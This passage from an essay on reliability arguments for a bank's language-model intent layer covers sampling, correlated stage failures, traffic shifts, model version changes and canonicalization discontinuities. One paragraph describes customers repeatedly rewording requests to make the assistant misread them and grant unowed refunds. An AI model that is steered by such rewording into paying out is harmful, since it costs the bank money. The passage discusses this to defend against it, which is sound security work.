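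Staff can also write theft reports themselves, or have a language model write them. These reports are useful for finding mistakes, but a failure rate measured on them applies to real customers only if their wording resembles what customers actually write. Someone in an office may write "I would like to report a stolen card" more often than a person who has just been robbed.

### When the argument breaks down

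A rewriter that writes free text has no fixed list of outputs, so developers can't test them all. Some intent layers have the same problem. In the toolkit that Rebedea and colleagues describe, for example, the model can write forms that aren't on the developer's list. Developers can restore a fixed list by having code compare each output with the approved forms and send any output that doesn't match to the fallback. This increases F, so the fallback needs more testing.

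Extracted values also make the list much longer, because the single "send money" label can come with a huge number of combinations of recipient and amount. If the developers draw a random amount for each of the 300 runs, the result bounds the average failure rate across the amounts they draw from. The main model could still fail on every payment above £10,000 if such payments are rare. It is better to have ordinary code carry out the payment, because a developer can find the line that compares the amount with a limit and test the values on either side of it.

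A second problem arises if the main model receives anything besides the form. In the tests, it received only "card not arrived". If the live product adds the customer's original message or the earlier conversation, the main model gets inputs that nobody has tested, and the 300 successful runs no longer show how often it fails. The developers could attach real conversation histories to the forms during testing, but they would again be estimating an average from a sample.

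Conversations also complicate the statistics. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat tasks as independent only when each one starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks. Their method doesn't cover long conversations or agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues likewise limit their system to single messages. If the bank tests only opening messages, its claim should cover only those.

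Using one model for both parts does not invalidate the sum, as long as the two failure rates are accurate. But multiplying failure rates can understate the risk when the parts share a model. For example, if the layer has a 2% error rate and a final check misses 10% of mistakes, multiplying gives 0.2%, which is too low if the layer and the check tend to misread the same messages.

Bensalem and colleagues warn that using a single model for several stages can make them all fail at once. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and all the stages work on the same plan. Tunctürk and colleagues similarly point out that running several copies of the final model can't correct an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage. For example, if the layer turns a theft report into a delivery question, a vote among three main models will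 produce a delivery date and leave the theft unaddressed.

The results also depend on traffic staying the same. Suppose the bank launches a new credit card, and questions about it soon make up 10% of messages. If the layer misreads 20% of those questions and still misreads 2% of the other messages, its overall error rate rises to 3.8%, well above the interval of 1.6% to 2.6%, even though the layer itself hasn't changed.

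The bank can allow for some uncertainty about its traffic. Tunctürk and colleagues first assumed that 20% of the inputs were substances with a single hazard statement, then let this share vary from 5% to 35%. This widened the range of their estimated failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The approach can account for changes in the mix of requests the bank has already tested, but not for new kinds such as the credit card questions.

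A new model version can change the results too. Bensalem and colleagues note that after a model update, the argument keeps its structure but its probabilities must be measured again. Developers may not know about an update if they call a model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. Tunctürk and colleagues used such names for two of their three models, so anyone who repeats the study may test different models. The bank should choose a dated version where the provider offers one, and run the form tests again before switching to another version. If the layer and the main model are the same model, a switch affects both sets of results.

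Finally, testing on a random sample of messages measures the error rate for customers who are not trying to make the assistant fail. A customer who wants a refund that the bank doesn't owe can keep rewording the request. At a 2% error rate, 35 independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one misreading, and a customer who learns from each reply would do better than that. Once a wording works, the customer can reuse it or share it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat this as a question of security, which requires assumptions about what an attacker can do, and keep it separate from reliability under ordinary use. The bank should have code check the account records before it pays a refund, so that no wording is enough to get one.

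### Why borderline messages jump between forms

Even an accurate layer has to treat some very similar messages differently. In the series that runs from "my card never came" to "my card was taken", the canonical form has to change somewhere between two neighbouring messages. A better model can move the change to a more sensible place but can't remove it.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves a related result about geometric data, such as the positions of atoms in a molecule. Rotating a molecule doesn't change what it is, so a program can canonicalize molecules by turning each one to a standard orientation before a neural network processes it. Each equivalence class contains all the rotated versions of one molecule.

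One natural rule for points on a flat surface is to rotate them around a fixed center until the first point is directly to the right of the center. If the first point is already just right of the center and another point is 5 cm to the right, the rule changes nothing. If the first point is instead just left of the center, the rule rotates all the points by 180 degrees and the other point ends up 5 cm to the left, so a tiny change in the input has moved that point by 10 cm.

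Dym and colleagues show that, in two or more dimensions, every rule for rotations has such jumps if the data can contain at least as many points as there are dimensions. The network's final output can then jump too, even if the network itself responds smoothly to small changes. Some other kinds of canonicalization avoid the problem. Sorting a list of numbers is continuous because a small change to one number changes the sorted list only slightly.

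The theorem is analogous to the bank's problem but doesn't prove anything about it. The theorem concerns exact symmetries of points in space, whereas messages are text, and nobody has an exact rule for which messages mean the same thing. The jump in the bank's layer has a simpler explanation, which is that the list of forms is finite.

The mathematical remedy is to average the network's outputs over several standard positions instead of choosing one, with weights that change gradually as the input changes. The bank can't average a blocked card and a delivery date, but it can ask a clarifying question when both forms are plausible. The system then jumps between an answer and a question, which does less harm than jumping between two different actions.

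Borderline messages also affect retesting. Two versions of a layer can each misread 60 of the same 3,000 messages but disagree on 80, because the second fixed 40 old errors and made 40 new ones. The error rate is unchanged, yet some customers who used to get the right treatment no longer do. After each change, the developers should compare the two versions message by message and read the messages whose canonical form has changed.

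### Where the argument fits in an assurance case

An assurance case is a document that states a claim about a system and gives the argument and evidence for it. A brief search found no published assurance case that relies on a canonicalization layer, though one may exist. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues build a related kind of case for AI voice agents in healthcare, using a general pattern for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable.

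Dong and colleagues argue that developers should build the filters around language models as carefully as safety-critical software, following a systematic process from specification to release. They cite ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, and DO-178B/C, which covers aircraft software. They suggest statistical guarantees for individual requirements, and a safety argument to organize the evidence and explain it to the people affected. The fifty-form calculation could be evidence for one such requirement.

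Bensalem and colleagues consider that approach valuable but insufficient, because no single filter has all the information it would need. Some facts become available only later. Suppose a customer asks the bank to send Ana £60, and the layer produces the right form. If another payment then empties the account, the transfer should not go ahead, although the layer made no mistake. The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim about the check that the bank makes just before the money leaves the account.
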